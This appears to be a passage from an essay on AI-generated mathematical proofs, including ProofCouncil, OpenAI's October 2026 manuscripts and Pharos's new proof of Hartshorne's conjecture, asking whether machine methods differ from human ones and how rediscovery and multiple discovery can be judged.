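A problem in probability from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov produced a more independent match. A system called ProofCouncil based its partial solution on a test for colourings that, after a trivial rescaling, is a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. For a list of numbers whose sum is not negative, the conjecture gives a minimum for how many groups of a certain size must also have a nonnegative sum. ProofCouncil's solution never mentioned the conjecture, and so missed a published theorem that would have extended its answer. It would probably have used that theorem if it had taken the test from papers on the conjecture, which suggests that it reached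 the test by working on the problem itself.

Some of the systems' arguments differed from the human ones. Abouzaid and colleagues give examples from three problems, including one about random processes that a system solved with a new approach that impressed the referees. The organisers had tried to exclude problems with a standard solution or a closely related proof in the literature. Machines and people would most easily reach the same argument on those problems, so it is unclear how often their arguments differ in general.

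A third batch of ten problems followed in October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research*, ProofCouncil passed nine, and GPT-6 Astra passed seven with a single call for each problem. The other three systems passed four, three and none. The referees scored correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. If systems this capable missed a human proof, that would be much more informative than it was in February, but somebody would have to compare the methods of proof as well as grade the answers.

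### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because they shared a sign error. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, and that about 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean.

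The claims include a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, who wrote that a person who had done this would receive "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. Many of the results still need expert review.

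A proof in Lean can show that an argument is valid, but not that it is new. OpenAI had already faced complaints about this in August, when it published ten results from Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that OpenAI's system generated the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts. In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* (2026), Steve Miller of Yeshiva University objected to the handling of earlier work. Missing citations make rediscovery hard to study, because a reader can't tell whether the model used an earlier paper or reached the same idea without it.

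Unpublished work can leak too. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is wrong, the overlap could be ordinary multiple discovery, but people outside the company can't rerun the model to check.

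The same difficulty affects the October manuscripts. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims that one agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Early comments on the manuscripts are better evidence of how hard they are to read than of whether their methods are new. Information Age describes a mathematician who looked up a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A proof can be unreadable because its ideas are unfamiliar or because it explains familiar ideas badly. Until specialists understand the proofs, nobody can say how many use approaches that people would have taken.

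Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, found a related difference between AI texts and human papers on 11 problems for which AI systems had reported a solution or progress. The AI texts gave less attention to explaining their methods, by 1.18 times the normal spread among the human papers. Ding measured how the texts present their results rather than how anyone found them, but the difference suggests that AI accounts are weakest on the information needed to compare proofs.

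### When two attempts find the same proof

Robin Hartshorne conjectured in 1970 that a certain geometric property belongs only to projective spaces, which are ordinary spaces with extra points added at infinity. Shigefumi Mori proved it in 1979, but his proof worked indirectly, through arithmetic modulo prime numbers. An AI system called Pharos, which coordinates many agents running on GPT-6 Astra, has since produced a proof that avoids this step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the run took just under 20 hours without human help and established 273 smaller facts, four of which appear in the final proof.

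So Mori's proof isn't the only way to prove the theorem. But a second run of Pharos, which began with hints from experts, found the same new proof in less than 12 hours. This may be because there are few ways to avoid the detour, or because both runs used the same model and the second was helped by the hints.

Researchers working separately can now reach the same result because they used the same AI model. Scientific American describes how Ananth and Sahai submitted a paper three hours and 18 minutes before another researcher, Ragavan, submitted one with overlapping results. Neither paper was public at the time, but both teams had used the same underlying model, which supplied the main ideas of Ananth and Sahai's proof. Without knowing about the model, a sociologist such as Merton would have seen the overlap as a striking multiple discovery.

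*From Solvers to Research* describes a 2026 result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points that the Riemann hypothesis concerns. The result shows that at least 67.25007 percent of them lie on a particular line and do not coincide with other zeros. A later, independent preprint reached the same figure. Mathematicians expect the true share to be 100 percent, so the figure reflects the limit of the method used. Two unrelated methods are unlikely to have exactly the same limit, so the two proofs probably share a method.

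### Human questions and human definitions

In all these cases, people chose the questions. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examined 50 conjectures that papers reported as resolved with substantial use of AI, 14 of them related to Erdős. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a catalogue of 3,084 problems for AI-assisted research, all from collections such as Bloom's or lists associated with famous mathematicians.

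Much of a discovery lies in finding the right question. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid and colleagues cite the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the shape of three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it in the early 2000s, but first William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about such spaces, and Richard Hamilton a new process for smoothing them. A machine given the conjecture and their ideas could repeat Perelman's proof without showing that it would have invented those ideas itself.

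*Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) gives a small example from October 2026. The author had found a lower bound needed for one of the paper's theorems. When the author asked GPT-6 Astra for lower bounds, it didn't suggest this one, but it could prove the bound once it had the statement. Astra also supplied a key part of the theorem's proof, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain why it missed the bound.

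People also decide what counts as an interesting answer. In *First Proof*, Lauren Williams asked for a random process that settles into a particular pattern of probabilities. The models used a general recipe that works for any pattern by building the desired probabilities into the process. Williams had ruled this out as trivial, because mathematicians wanted a process that would explain where the pattern came from. A learner whose only goal was to produce the right probabilities would have no reason to reject the recipe.

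Even the most surprising AI results have kept to human questions and concepts. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he believed the number could never grow much faster than *n*. An AI system disproved this in 2026 using class field theory, an existing branch of advanced number theory that seems far from geometry. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) suggests that to find the disproof, a person would have needed to know this theory and to try seriously to disprove something Erdős often said he believed.

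AM arrived at prime numbers by choosing which concepts to investigate, but it used rules that Lenat had taken from human mathematics. In a modern test, a capable system would have to choose its own questions and definitions, which researchers would then compare with human ones. In June 2026, First Proof's organisers wrote that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.
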